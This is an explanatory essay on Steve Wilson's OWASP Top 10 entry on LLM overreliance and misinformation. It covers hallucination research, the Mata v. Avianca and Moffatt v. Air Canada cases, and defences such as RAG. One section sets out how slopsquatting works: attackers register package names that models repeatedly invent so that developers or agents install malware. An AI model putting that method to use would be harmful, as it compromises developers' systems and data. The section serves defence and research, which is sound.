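# Steve Wilson on hallucination, overreliance and misinformation as security problems

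## Wilson, the OWASP list and the 2023 entry on overreliance

Steve Wilson is a software executive who founded the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, a widely used list of security risks. A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text to predict and generate text. Chatbots, coding assistants and agents all contain one. These models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fabricated output that looks accurate. Wilson argues that hallucination is a security and liability risk for whoever deploys the model, even when nobody is attacking it. The list has included a version of that argument since 2023, at first under the name "overreliance", which means that a person or system trusts model output without checking it enough. Hundreds of volunteers worked on the list, so it reflects what the project agreed on under Wilson's leadership. His talks, interviews and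 book are a better guide to his own views.

Wilson started an AI company in 1992, joined the early Java team at Sun Microsystems, and later worked at Oracle and Citrix. When he began the OWASP list, he was chief product officer at the application security company Contrast Security. In the conference talk *Building Secure AI Agents*, Wilson (2025) introduced himself as chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, which sells AI tools for detecting intrusions. Both companies sell security products, so he has a commercial interest in how seriously businesses take security risks.

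### How the list began

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. An OWASP Top 10 ranks the most serious weaknesses in one kind of software and gives each a definition, examples, attack scenarios and preventive measures. Jeff Williams wrote the first one, for web applications, in 2001. In *Steve Wilson and Pamela Isom*, an interview on AI or Not, Wilson called such documents "fundamentally mostly lists of problems". The LLM list is for developers who build a model into their own product.

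In the spring of 2023 Wilson collected research papers and blog posts on LLM security and summarised them with ChatGPT. He then gave it a few entries from the web list and asked it to draft a Top 10 in the same format. He writes in a chapter of his book, O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, that he sent the draft to Williams, by then Contrast's chief technology officer, without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it, and that Williams encouraged him. The list would soon warn against unchecked model output, and Williams was about the best-qualified person available to check this draft.

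OWASP approved the project in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. Wilson had expected perhaps ten volunteers and got hundreds in the first week. The group had more than 370 members when OWASP (2023) issued version 0.5, a preview with entries dated 1 July. It had more than 440 when OWASP (2023) issued version 0.9, a release candidate. OWASP (2023) published version 1.0 on 1 August.

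OWASP chose the list's entries by expert judgement. According to version 1.1, dated 16 October (OWASP, 2023), members brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 distinct threats, and cut them to ten through several rounds of voting. Sub-teams and the public then reviewed each entry. The published procedure includes no count of how often each kind of failure had happened. John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core group, told Infosecurity Magazine that prompt injection, input that makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend, came first because developers face it whatever model they use. Insecure plugin design ranked lower because it arises only in applications with plugins, and overreliance came ninth.

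The magazine also remarked that overreliance and excessive agency (OWASP's name for giving an LLM application more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs) can sound more like psychological biases than technical vulnerabilities. Wilson replied, "Because LLMs are based on human language databases, these become relevant threats." This explains why attacks can now be written in plain English, but not why believing a false sentence belongs on the same list as malicious code.

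In a 2023 episode of the podcast What's the BUZZ?, *Secure Your LLM Against Common Vulnerabilities*, Wilson explained why overreliance is a security problem. Security engineers draw trust boundaries around an application and treat whatever crosses them from outside as untrusted. Wilson's group had come to recommend treating an LLM's output the same way. An attacker may have corrupted the text, or the model may have made it up, and the component or person that receives it usually has no way to tell. Wilson said an organisation can put itself at risk by over-relying on the output "even if you're not explicitly being attacked".

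### Why a model produces fluent falsehoods

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, appends it and repeats. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model until its probabilities resemble those of a very large body of text. The output is fluent because most of that text is fluent. But a false sentence can be just as probable as a true one, and nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true. Wilson's description in the podcast, "statistical models about word groupings", is loose but fair for pretraining.

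*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of them at OpenAI, traces hallucination to a more general cause than next-token prediction. Its result covers any model fitted to the distribution of language, however the model generates words, and holds even if the training text contains no errors.

The proof compares writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Take all plausible statements and split them into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Now set a quiz in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. The model takes the quiz through its own probabilities: a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for the share of quiz items it gets wrong and $\mathrm{err}$ for the probability that it generates an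 error when writing freely. Then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The two subtracted terms are usually small. There are far more wrong answers than right ones (364 wrong dates for every birthday), and $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that ordinary pretraining pushes towards zero. So a model that can't tell true statements from false ones in some area will write false ones there, at roughly twice its error rate on the quiz or more.

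This causes trouble where the training data has gaps. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen often enough. Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. (Facts seen once are a standard statistical proxy for facts never seen.) When they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely a model is to fabricate something about it. The same paper finds that models behave in much the same way when asked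 about concepts that do not exist.

The way models are tested helps explain why a finished product doesn't just output "I don't know". Developers put the pretrained model through further training, partly to reduce hallucination, and then compare it with rivals on standard tests. Most of those tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know"; the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses nine points, for example, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

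A related cause of the tone is that developers often train models on human ratings of their answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 paper, points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training then rewards models for sounding certain as well as, or instead of, being accurate.

Kalai and colleagues do not think hallucination is inevitable in every system. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would be much less useful. A company that builds on a general-purpose model should reasonably expect some answers to be false and many of the false ones to sound confident.

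### The text of LLM09

In version 1.1 of the OWASP list, LLM09: Overreliance describes the danger that arises when an LLM "produces erroneous information and provides it in an authoritative manner" and people or systems trust it "without oversight or confirmation". OWASP says this can lead to a security breach, misinformation, miscommunication, legal issues and reputational damage. It also warns that source code written by an LLM can introduce vulnerabilities that nobody notices.

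The entry gives two common examples. In one, the model presents inaccurate information as highly authoritative, the overall system lacks proper checks to handle this, and the user comes to harm. In the other, the model suggests insecure or faulty code, and developers add it to their software without verifying it. OWASP's *LLM09*, the project's web page for the entry, has the same text, along with eight preventive measures such as cross-checking output and warning users.

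OWASP's earlier version 0.9 opened by calling overreliance "a security vulnerability that occurs when systems or people depend on LLMs" for decisions or content without sufficient oversight. A repost of the version 1.0 entry, *LLM09*, has nearly the same sentence but omits the words "a security vulnerability". Between August and October, the opening sentence changed from describing people and systems that depend on a model to describing a model that makes errors.

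The revised examples put more of the blame on the user, whereas that change, read alone, seems to shift blame from the user to the machine. Versions 0.9 and 1.0 had five examples. Four described little more than bad output: inaccurate information, incoherent text, a misleading blend of sources, and insecure code. The fifth was a provider's failure to tell users about the risks. Version 1.1 kept only the inaccurate information and the insecure code, and added a failure to check the output to both. It also added "security breach" to the harms in the definition. These changes make the entry narrower and better for a security list, since wrong answers alone no longer qualify.

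Despite the revision, the one-sentence summary at the front of version 1.1 still begins with "systems or people overly depending on LLMs", as it did in version 0.9. The new wording may not be Wilson's. He signed the introduction as project lead, but Ads Dawson led both the release and the work on its entries.

### Where the weakness sits

Between them, the two wordings contain an argument with four steps:

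1. The model produces false output.
2. The output has an authoritative tone.
3. No person or system checks it.
4. Harm follows.

The model's developer has most influence over the first two steps. Whoever builds or deploys the application has most control over the third, which is the one they can change without retraining anything. If an editor catches the false answer, there's no harm. In OWASP's sense, the vulnerability is in the whole arrangement, so an application can be vulnerable even when each part works as designed. The model generates likely text, the interface displays it, and the user reads it, but nobody put a check in between.

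Either a person or an institution can fail to check an AI's output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, a 2025 paper, gives a medical example of each: a doctor follows an incorrect AI diagnosis, or a hospital adopts AI diagnostics without adequate procedures for verifying them. The hospital's failure is closer to what a security team means by a design flaw, because it will recur with every doctor. In its *artificial intelligence overreliance* guidance, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, defines overreliance as a vulnerability and warns that people may assume "the AI checked it" when it may not have.

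The second step matters less than the entry's opening suggests. OWASP's definition covers systems as well as people, and a confident tone matters to a human reader but does not affect a program that acts on a model's answer. For automated uses, the chain therefore has three links.

Version 1.1 also separates overreliance from insecure output handling, which concerns failures to validate and sanitise model output before it reaches other software. If an application passes model output straight into a system shell, for example, an attacker may be able to run code on the server. Filters can prevent much of this, but a filter that strips JavaScript from a chatbot's reply won't catch a wrong deadline written in plain English. Checking the deadline requires a source of truth, which is harder to build than a filter, and a reader could fairly ask whether its absence is a security flaw or an ordinary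 quality problem.

### Which scenarios need an attacker

Wilson claims that the harm can occur without an attack, so it matters how many of the entry's four scenarios involve an attacker.

Two scenarios in the 2023 entry involve an attacker. In one, a news organisation relies heavily on an LLM to write articles, and a malicious actor feeds the model misleading information so that the organisation spreads disinformation. In the other, a model recommends a software library that does not exist, and a developer who trusts it installs a malicious package. For this to happen, someone must have published malicious code under the invented name.

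In the third scenario, a development team accepts a model's suggestions, which introduce insecure default settings or practices into the application. The flaw can arise without an attacker, but a breach still requires someone to exploit it.

Only the fourth example involves no attacker. In it, the AI unintentionally plagiarises, which leads to copyright trouble and a loss of trust in the organisation. Plagiarised text may be accurate, so the example fits the entry only because OWASP counts "inappropriate" content as well as false content. It therefore does little to show that false output is dangerous by itself.

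The scenarios are a poor match for Wilson's broader claim, perhaps partly because each entry has to fill a heading called "Example Attack Scenarios". The first common example, which involves a misled user and missing checks, fits the claim much better, but it is abstract. The entry's reference list includes a more concrete example, a Washington Post article from January 2023 about a news site that used AI to write articles, with results described in the headline as "a journalistic disaster".

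## The cases cited for the argument: court filings, an airline chatbot and invented software packages

The 2023 entry relied mostly on made-up scenarios, although real cases were already accumulating. Its replacement, OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, cites court filings containing legal decisions that ChatGPT invented, an airline chatbot's wrong advice about a refund, and software libraries that do not exist. The filings and the refund advice cost somebody money with no attacker involved. Exploiting the invented libraries does take an attacker, but the attacker doesn't have to break into anything.

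### Fabricated citations in court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed federal precedents, but his firm's research service gave him limited access to them. He used ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family and thought was a kind of search engine.

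Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) quotes Schwartz's prompts to ChatGPT. He first asked it to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit, then asked for case law, specific holdings and "more cases". ChatGPT produced summaries of decisions that do not exist. On 1 March 2023 the firm filed a document citing them. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury. He had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases.

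The lawyers who cited the cases had several chances to catch the error. Avianca's lawyers told the court two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz had looked for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it either. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". When Judge Castel ordered copies in April, Schwartz's side submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". It starts with a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

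The lawyers eventually admitted that six of the decisions were fake. Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two of them and their firm and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

In *Mata*, a chatbot's false output led the opposing side and the court to waste time and money. The case supports the warning about overreliance better than it supports a claim about the liability of companies that offer chatbots to the public. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he based his finding of bad faith on how the lawyers behaved after others had questioned the cases. If they had come clean in March or April, he wrote, the record "would look quite different". He penalized the people who had trusted the output, and OpenAI, which ran the chatbot, was not a party.

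Other lawyers made the same mistake despite the publicity. The software developer Simon Willison had expected the story to "inoculate" the profession, but later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. NPR (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025. The database listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and the software vendor Vaquill found 2,184 in the version of 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States.

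That is a tenfold rise in fifteen months, though some of it must come from judges and opposing parties learning to look for these errors. The database includes filings by people who represent themselves, and it misses any errors that nobody caught.

Individual penalties are often modest. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite invented citations because they are right on the merits. Specialist legal tools also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant documents and gives them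 to the model before it answers.

### The airline chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out such requests after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within a week, and never got the refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

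Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one page of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

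The airline chatbot case is the closest match to Wilson's argument. There was no attacker, and the company that deployed the chatbot paid. Wilson picked the case from about half a dozen examples for his 2025 conference talk in Las Vegas. His retelling is broadly right but a little imprecise. He guessed that the dispute was over "one or two thousand dollars", whereas Moffatt had claimed C$880. He also said the judge had equated the bot with a human agent or information on the website, but Rivers compared it only with a static web page. OWASP's 2025 entry is even less precise, because it mentions "operational disruptions" when the decision concerns one customer's refund.

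Wilson added that "there are now legal precedents" making companies responsible for what their bots tell people. That is too strong if "precedent" means a ruling that other courts must follow, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts or its own other members. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, as the law firm Lerners explains, and Bridges (2024), in *Air Canada's Chatbot case*, compares it to Ontario's Small Claims Court. It must follow the courts above it. For example, when British Columbia's Court of Appeal ruled on flight-compensation claims in August 2026, the Civil Resolution Tribunal (2026) announced that it had to follow the ruling.

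*Moffatt* was also a limited test of the law. Neither side had a lawyer, and Air Canada relied on contract terms without producing them, so Rivers did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. Neither Wilson nor OWASP cites a higher court that has adopted the ruling.

The principle does not depend on *Moffatt*, however. Rivers applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation, citing a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada:

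- the company owed the customer a duty of care;
- what it told the customer was untrue or misleading;
- it was negligent in saying so;
- the customer reasonably relied on it;
- the customer lost money as a result.

That test already applies to a company that publishes a wrong deadline on an ordinary web page. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) therefore calls the ruling an "incremental development" of earlier law on automated tools. A higher court would probably reach the same result on the same facts, so Wilson's practical advice is sounder than his legal claim.

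*Moffatt*, the best-known liability case about hallucination, may not involve a hallucination, or even an LLM. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Customer-service bots of that period commonly gave scripted replies, so a person may have written the wrong answer. The legal point still holds, because Rivers thought the source of the words made no difference.

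### Packages that do not exist

Programmers install packages, which are libraries of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In OWASP's 2023 scenario, a model invents a package name and an attacker publishes malicious code under that name. This attack is now called slopsquatting, and OWASP's 2025 entry keeps the scenario.

OWASP's 2025 entry cites an early demonstration, a 2024 post by Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security. Lanyado found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 invented more than a fifth of the packages they recommended. He also published a package under an invented name as a test. tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists — and It's Malicious* (2026) reports that the package, which was empty and harmless, was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so this figure is not a count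 of fooled developers. The name also appeared in the installation instructions of a large technology company's open-source project, which is more telling.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured the problem on a much larger scale in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and tasks that an LLM had written from descriptions of popular packages, which produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected package names from installation commands in the code and by asking each model which packages the task needed, and counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from a copy of the registry's list.

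Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2%, while the open-source models averaged 21.7%. The rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 5.8% and 4.1%, far below Lanyado's estimates.

### Why repetition makes the attack possible

A hallucination rate alone is a poor measure of the danger. An attacker has to register a name before the victim's model recommends it, so a name that appears only once is useless. If a name appears with probability $p$ each time someone asks a certain question, and $n$ people ask it after the attacker has registered the name, then about $np$ of them will get the malicious recommendation, so the attacker needs names with a high $p$.

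Models often repeat the package names they invent. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced a hallucinated package and ran each one ten more times. Of the false names, 43% appeared in all ten reruns and 39% appeared in none. An attacker can therefore ask a popular model common programming questions, note which false names recur, and register packages under them. Developers word their questions differently from one another, so names should recur less often in practice than in this test.

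The same invented package names recur because they are often the ones the model rates most probable. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. Making the models always choose the most probable next token lowered that only to 19.3%.

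### Newer models and real attacks

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment of Spracklen and colleagues in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models hallucinated between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names, about the same as the commercial models of 2024. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the others. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several companies. Churilov estimated that a search of this size would cost an attacker about $1,160. He did not test agents (applications that can act, such as by running commands), which might look a package up before recommending it.

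*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 22%, for the programming language Rust, using models that included GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus. That figure mostly measures other kinds of error. Nearly half of the false names were real parts of existing libraries that the model referred to incorrectly. Mentioning a package in Rust code also doesn't download it, because the developer must first list it in a separate file.

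Confirmed malicious use is rare so far. When Churilov checked the registries again in November, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 hallucinated names, about 1%. One of the 25 had contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and he did not inspect the contents of the other 22. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. None of this shows that an attacker chose a name because a model had invented it, or that a developer installed malware on a model's advice.

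Churilov's list of the names that all the models shared was public for six months by mistake. People registered the published names at about the same rate as the unpublished ones, so attackers did not visibly rush to use the list. However, the comparison was small and could have detected only a large increase in registrations.

### Willison's objection

Willison thinks this attention to invented code is misplaced. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025), he points out that when a model invents a method or library, the developer gets an error on running the program. The developer can fix the mistake or paste the error back into the model, and many coding agents do this automatically. False claims in prose don't produce errors, so a reader has to notice and check them. Willison worries more about code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

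He is right about most cases. An invented method in a real library fails, and so does an invented package that nobody has registered. About 99% of Churilov's names were still unregistered after six months. *Mata* also fits his contrast between code and prose. Schwartz's search for *Varghese* found nothing, which was much like an error message, but nothing stopped him from filing the document anyway.

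Willison's post does not cover the case where an attacker has already registered the invented package name. The installation then succeeds without an error. Python and JavaScript packages can run code while they install, so the malware may be active before the developer has tested anything. If the attacker has copied working functions into the package, the program may behave as expected. Running the code then sets off the attack without exposing the hallucination. An agent that repairs its own errors could make this worse, since the obvious response to a missing package is to install one with that name.

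Willison's test stops working once someone exploits the name, which is when a security team needs it. His ranking is reasonable for an individual developer who wants to know which errors will waste the most time, but it is a poor guide for a company whose build servers hold passwords and customer data.

### Defending against invented packages

Better models and better prompts reduce invented package names but don't eliminate them. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, RAG cut the Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. Zheng and colleagues found that RAG made little difference in Rust, and the rate rose slightly for one of their three models. Spracklen and colleagues cut one model's rate from 16.1% to 2.7% by training it further on valid answers, but its score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

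Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't show that it is safe, because anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither reviews first-time uploads. The same check works for court decisions because an outsider can't insert a fake case into the official reports. For packages, it will catch a name that nobody has registered, which would have failed to install anyway, but will pass one that an attacker has registered. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names while the model is writing them. The safety of this method depends on its list of valid names, and a list copied from a public registry may already include the attacker's package.

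A company can also keep a list of approved packages and block its developers from using any others. Registering a new name then gains the attacker nothing unless someone approves it. Spracklen and colleagues consider this more effective than checking the registry, but call it blunt because someone has to keep reviewing and updating the list.

Pinning versions protects a project from harmful updates to packages it already uses. The project records the exact version of each package, ideally with a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents, and the installer rejects anything that differs. Pinning does not help if a package was already malicious when the project first installed it.

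A package's age is another useful clue. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as hallucinated if it first appeared after the model's training data ends, because the model could not have learned about it. A company could hold such packages for review, though some will be legitimate new releases that an agent found by searching, and an attacker can get past the rule by registering a name and waiting for the next generation of models. When an agent is installing packages, the installer should enforce these rules itself, because a developer may not be watching.

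## The 2025 misinformation entry and Wilson's changing advice

When OWASP revised its list in November 2024, it could cite real cases, which the 2023 entry mostly lacked. It also renamed the ninth entry from "overreliance" to "misinformation", which OWASP uses to mean false or misleading model output that appears credible, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The entry now treats the output itself as the risk, and overreliance as a "related issue" that makes the damage worse.

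OWASP (2024) dates its web page for the new edition 17 November. Its press release of 19 November (OWASP, 2024) explains four changes to the list, but not the renaming. Abbasi's (2024) summary for the security company Qualys, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, describes the entry as a warning about "unquestioningly trusting LLM outputs", which sounds more like the old name than the new one.

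Before the revision, Wilson discussed a survey that had drawn more than 100 responses in an interview for Mello's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*. He said he was surprised that security people wanted advice on "things like safety and bias". The old title did not obviously cover biased training data or incomplete information, which the new entry names alongside hallucination as causes of misinformation. The interest in safety and bias may have been a motive for the revision, but this is only a guess.

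Wilson also told Mello that the new version would have a "significant new focus on data gathering". He admitted that the usual public records of software flaws were a poor fit for LLM risks. When the list came out, he described the process as brainstorming, voting and feedback from professionals. A project newsletter from OWASP (2024) mentions two rounds of voting. Misinformation seems to have kept ninth place mainly because of expert judgement.

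### What the new name gains and loses

The new name, "misinformation", suits the Air Canada case better than "overreliance", which implies that the customer trusted the chatbot too much. The tribunal found that trust reasonable. The new name suits the New York lawyers' case less well, because the court penalised them for how they used ChatGPT's output.

A drawback of the change is that a reader who sees only the 2025 title might conclude that the company just needs a better model. The 2023 title drew attention to the missing check, which a company can fix itself.

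Wilson cares more about the description than about tidy categories. In comments that the newsletter quotes, he calls the description "the most important thing to get right", because people first have to understand why they should worry. He also says that overlap between entries has never bothered him. By that standard the new entry is an improvement, since OWASP now gives four types of misinformation and links each to a published example:

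- factual inaccuracies, such as the airline's refund advice;
- unsupported claims, such as the invented court decisions;
- misrepresentation of expertise, where a chatbot gives a false impression of how well it handles a complex subject;
- unsafe code generation, where a model suggests insecure or non-existent libraries.

In the example of misrepresented expertise, chatbots falsely suggested that experts were still debating certain unsupported medical treatments. This example is unusual because the chatbots misled people by expressing doubt, whereas the 2023 entry warned about an authoritative tone. A company therefore can't solve the problem just by making its chatbot hedge more.

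OWASP also cut the attack scenarios from four to two. One is the familiar attack with invented package names. In the other, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP adds that the company's finances and reputation can suffer even if nobody attacks it, a point Wilson had made in a 2023 podcast. The section is still headed "Example Attack Scenarios". The medical case is hypothetical, so the real cases in the entry are better evidence.

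### Two lists of remedies

Both editions have eight preventive measures. OWASP added two in 2025 and dropped two, without explaining why in the entry.

| Measure | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve trusted documents before the model answers (RAG) | No | Yes, listed first |
| Fine-tune the model; use chain-of-thought prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Check output against trusted sources | Yes | Yes, with trained human reviewers |
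| Validate output automatically | Yes | Yes, especially where stakes are high |
| Compare several answers to one prompt | Yes | No |
| Split a task among several agents | Yes | No |
| Tell users about the risks | Yes | Yes |
| Design the interface to encourage careful use | Yes | Yes, with limits on intended use |
| Set secure coding practices | Yes | Yes |
| Train users | No | Yes |

Comparing answers, or voting, means running the same prompt several times and keeping the most common answer. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that at least three of five answers are wrong is then

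$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{5-k} \approx 0.058,$$

so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%, at five times the cost. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, the rate stays at 20%. Both patterns occur. Voting would have exposed DeepSeek-V3's guesses at a researcher's birthday, which differed each time, but it would have endorsed the invented package names that came back in every rerun by Spracklen and colleagues.

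In 2023, OWASP recommended splitting tasks among agents because an agent with a smaller job is less likely to hallucinate. This can help, but errors accumulate when each agent builds on the last one's work. If ten steps each succeed 97% of the time and mistakes go uncorrected, the whole chain succeeds only about 74% of the time.

OWASP understandably dropped task splitting, but dropping voting is a greater loss because it was the only measure on the 2023 list that could expose an invented fact without an outside source.

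Automatic validation needs an outside source, and the errors it catches depend on what it checks. Spellbook, a legal software company, counts 6,484 catalogued AI errors in legal work. Confirming that each cited authority exists would catch 3,583 of them and miss the other 2,901, or 45%. The missed errors include 1,077 quotations that appear nowhere in the source and 38 uses of law that is no longer valid. Most of the rest are real cases cited for the wrong point.

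The 2025 entry also advises companies to encourage users to cross-check output against trusted sources. This is sensible for a lawyer using ChatGPT, but not for an airline's customers. The tribunal in the Air Canada case, which OWASP cites in the same entry, did not expect customers to cross-check.

### Wilson's book and the open-book test

Wilson published his own advice two months before the new list, in *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security* (2024). The sixth of its twelve chapters, "Do Language Models Dream of Electric Sheep?", covers hallucination. A reader's notes, Sol's *Book Summary*, list the chapter's remedies as RAG, fine-tuning, chain-of-thought prompting, feedback loops and teaching users about the system's limits. According to the same notes, Wilson blames developers who fail to make those limits clear. If so, he holds whoever builds the application responsible,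 as he does in his liability argument.

On AI or Not, about a month after the book came out, Wilson explained the idea behind RAG by comparing an LLM to a student called to the whiteboard to answer from memory. A student who doesn't remember the answer works from general principles, and sometimes reaches a well-reasoned answer that is completely wrong. Developers, he said, have the model read the internet and then give it "closed book tests". He advised making the test open-book wherever possible, by giving the model the relevant material along with the question.

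His example was an Exabeam assistant that explains security alerts in plain English. The system gives the model a few kilobytes of information about one incident, and the model only has to make it readable. Wilson said it "doesn't hallucinate very often", though he gave no error rate and was describing his own company's product. The design is still sound, because the model doesn't have to supply the facts.

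A typical RAG system does this in four steps:

1. It cuts the company's documents into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It converts the user's question in the same way.
3. It finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.
4. It puts those passages into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them.

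The 2023 list mentioned embeddings but not retrieval. Its other measures mostly checked an answer after the model had written it, whereas RAG gives the model the source before it answers.

An open-book test can still go wrong if the student opens the wrong page or misreads the right one. Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the system fetches the right passage, $e_1$ the error rate when it does, and $e_0$ the error rate when it does not. The overall error rate is

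$$\mathrm{err} = r\,e_1 + (1-r)\,e_0 .$$

As a made-up example, suppose retrieval works for 90% of questions, and the model errs on 2% of those and 50% of the rest. The total error rate is then 6.8%, and nearly three quarters of the errors come from questions where retrieval failed. Halving the model's error rate when retrieval works would lower the total only to 5.9%, while raising the retrieval success rate $r$ to 95% would lower it to 4.4%.

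### A refund question, with and without retrieval

Suppose a shop accepts returns of sale items for 14 days. A customer wants to buy sale shoes as a present and asks the shop's chatbot whether she could return them after three weeks.

Without retrieval, the model has to answer from patterns in its training data. Many shops allow 30 days, so it is likely to reply "Yes, you have 30 days", which is wrong. Voting would not help, because the same plausible answer would probably win every time.

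With retrieval, the system fetches "Sale items: 14 days from purchase" from the returns page, and the model answers that three weeks would be too late. The customer can follow a link to check the answer.

Now suppose the shop shortened its return period from 30 days to 14 last month. The staff changed the returns page but left an old help article in the collection that the chatbot searches. The old article matches the question as closely as the new page does, since the two differ mainly in a number. If the system fetches the old article, the chatbot answers "Yes, you have 30 days" and links to an official page that gives the same number.

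The model invented nothing in this last case, so the answer is not strictly a hallucination, but it is still misinformation in OWASP's sense. The answer would pass an automated comparison with the retrieved passage, and a customer who followed the link would accept it too. If she buys the shoes and the shop refuses the refund, she has much the same complaint as Air Canada's customer. A better model would not fix this, so the shop has to remove old pages from the collection, or store a start and end date with each policy and search only the policies in force.

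Someone could also plant a false page. The 2025 edition lists RAG as the first remedy for misinformation, and it also has a new entry, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, on the security risks of RAG systems. OWASP added the entry because members had asked for guidance.

### How much hallucination remains with RAG

In tests, RAG has helped less than the open-book comparison suggests. It roughly halved the rate of invented packages in the 2026 Python test and made little difference in the Rust one. The legal research tools in the article that UNC Law Library cites used RAG and still hallucinated at least a sixth of the time.

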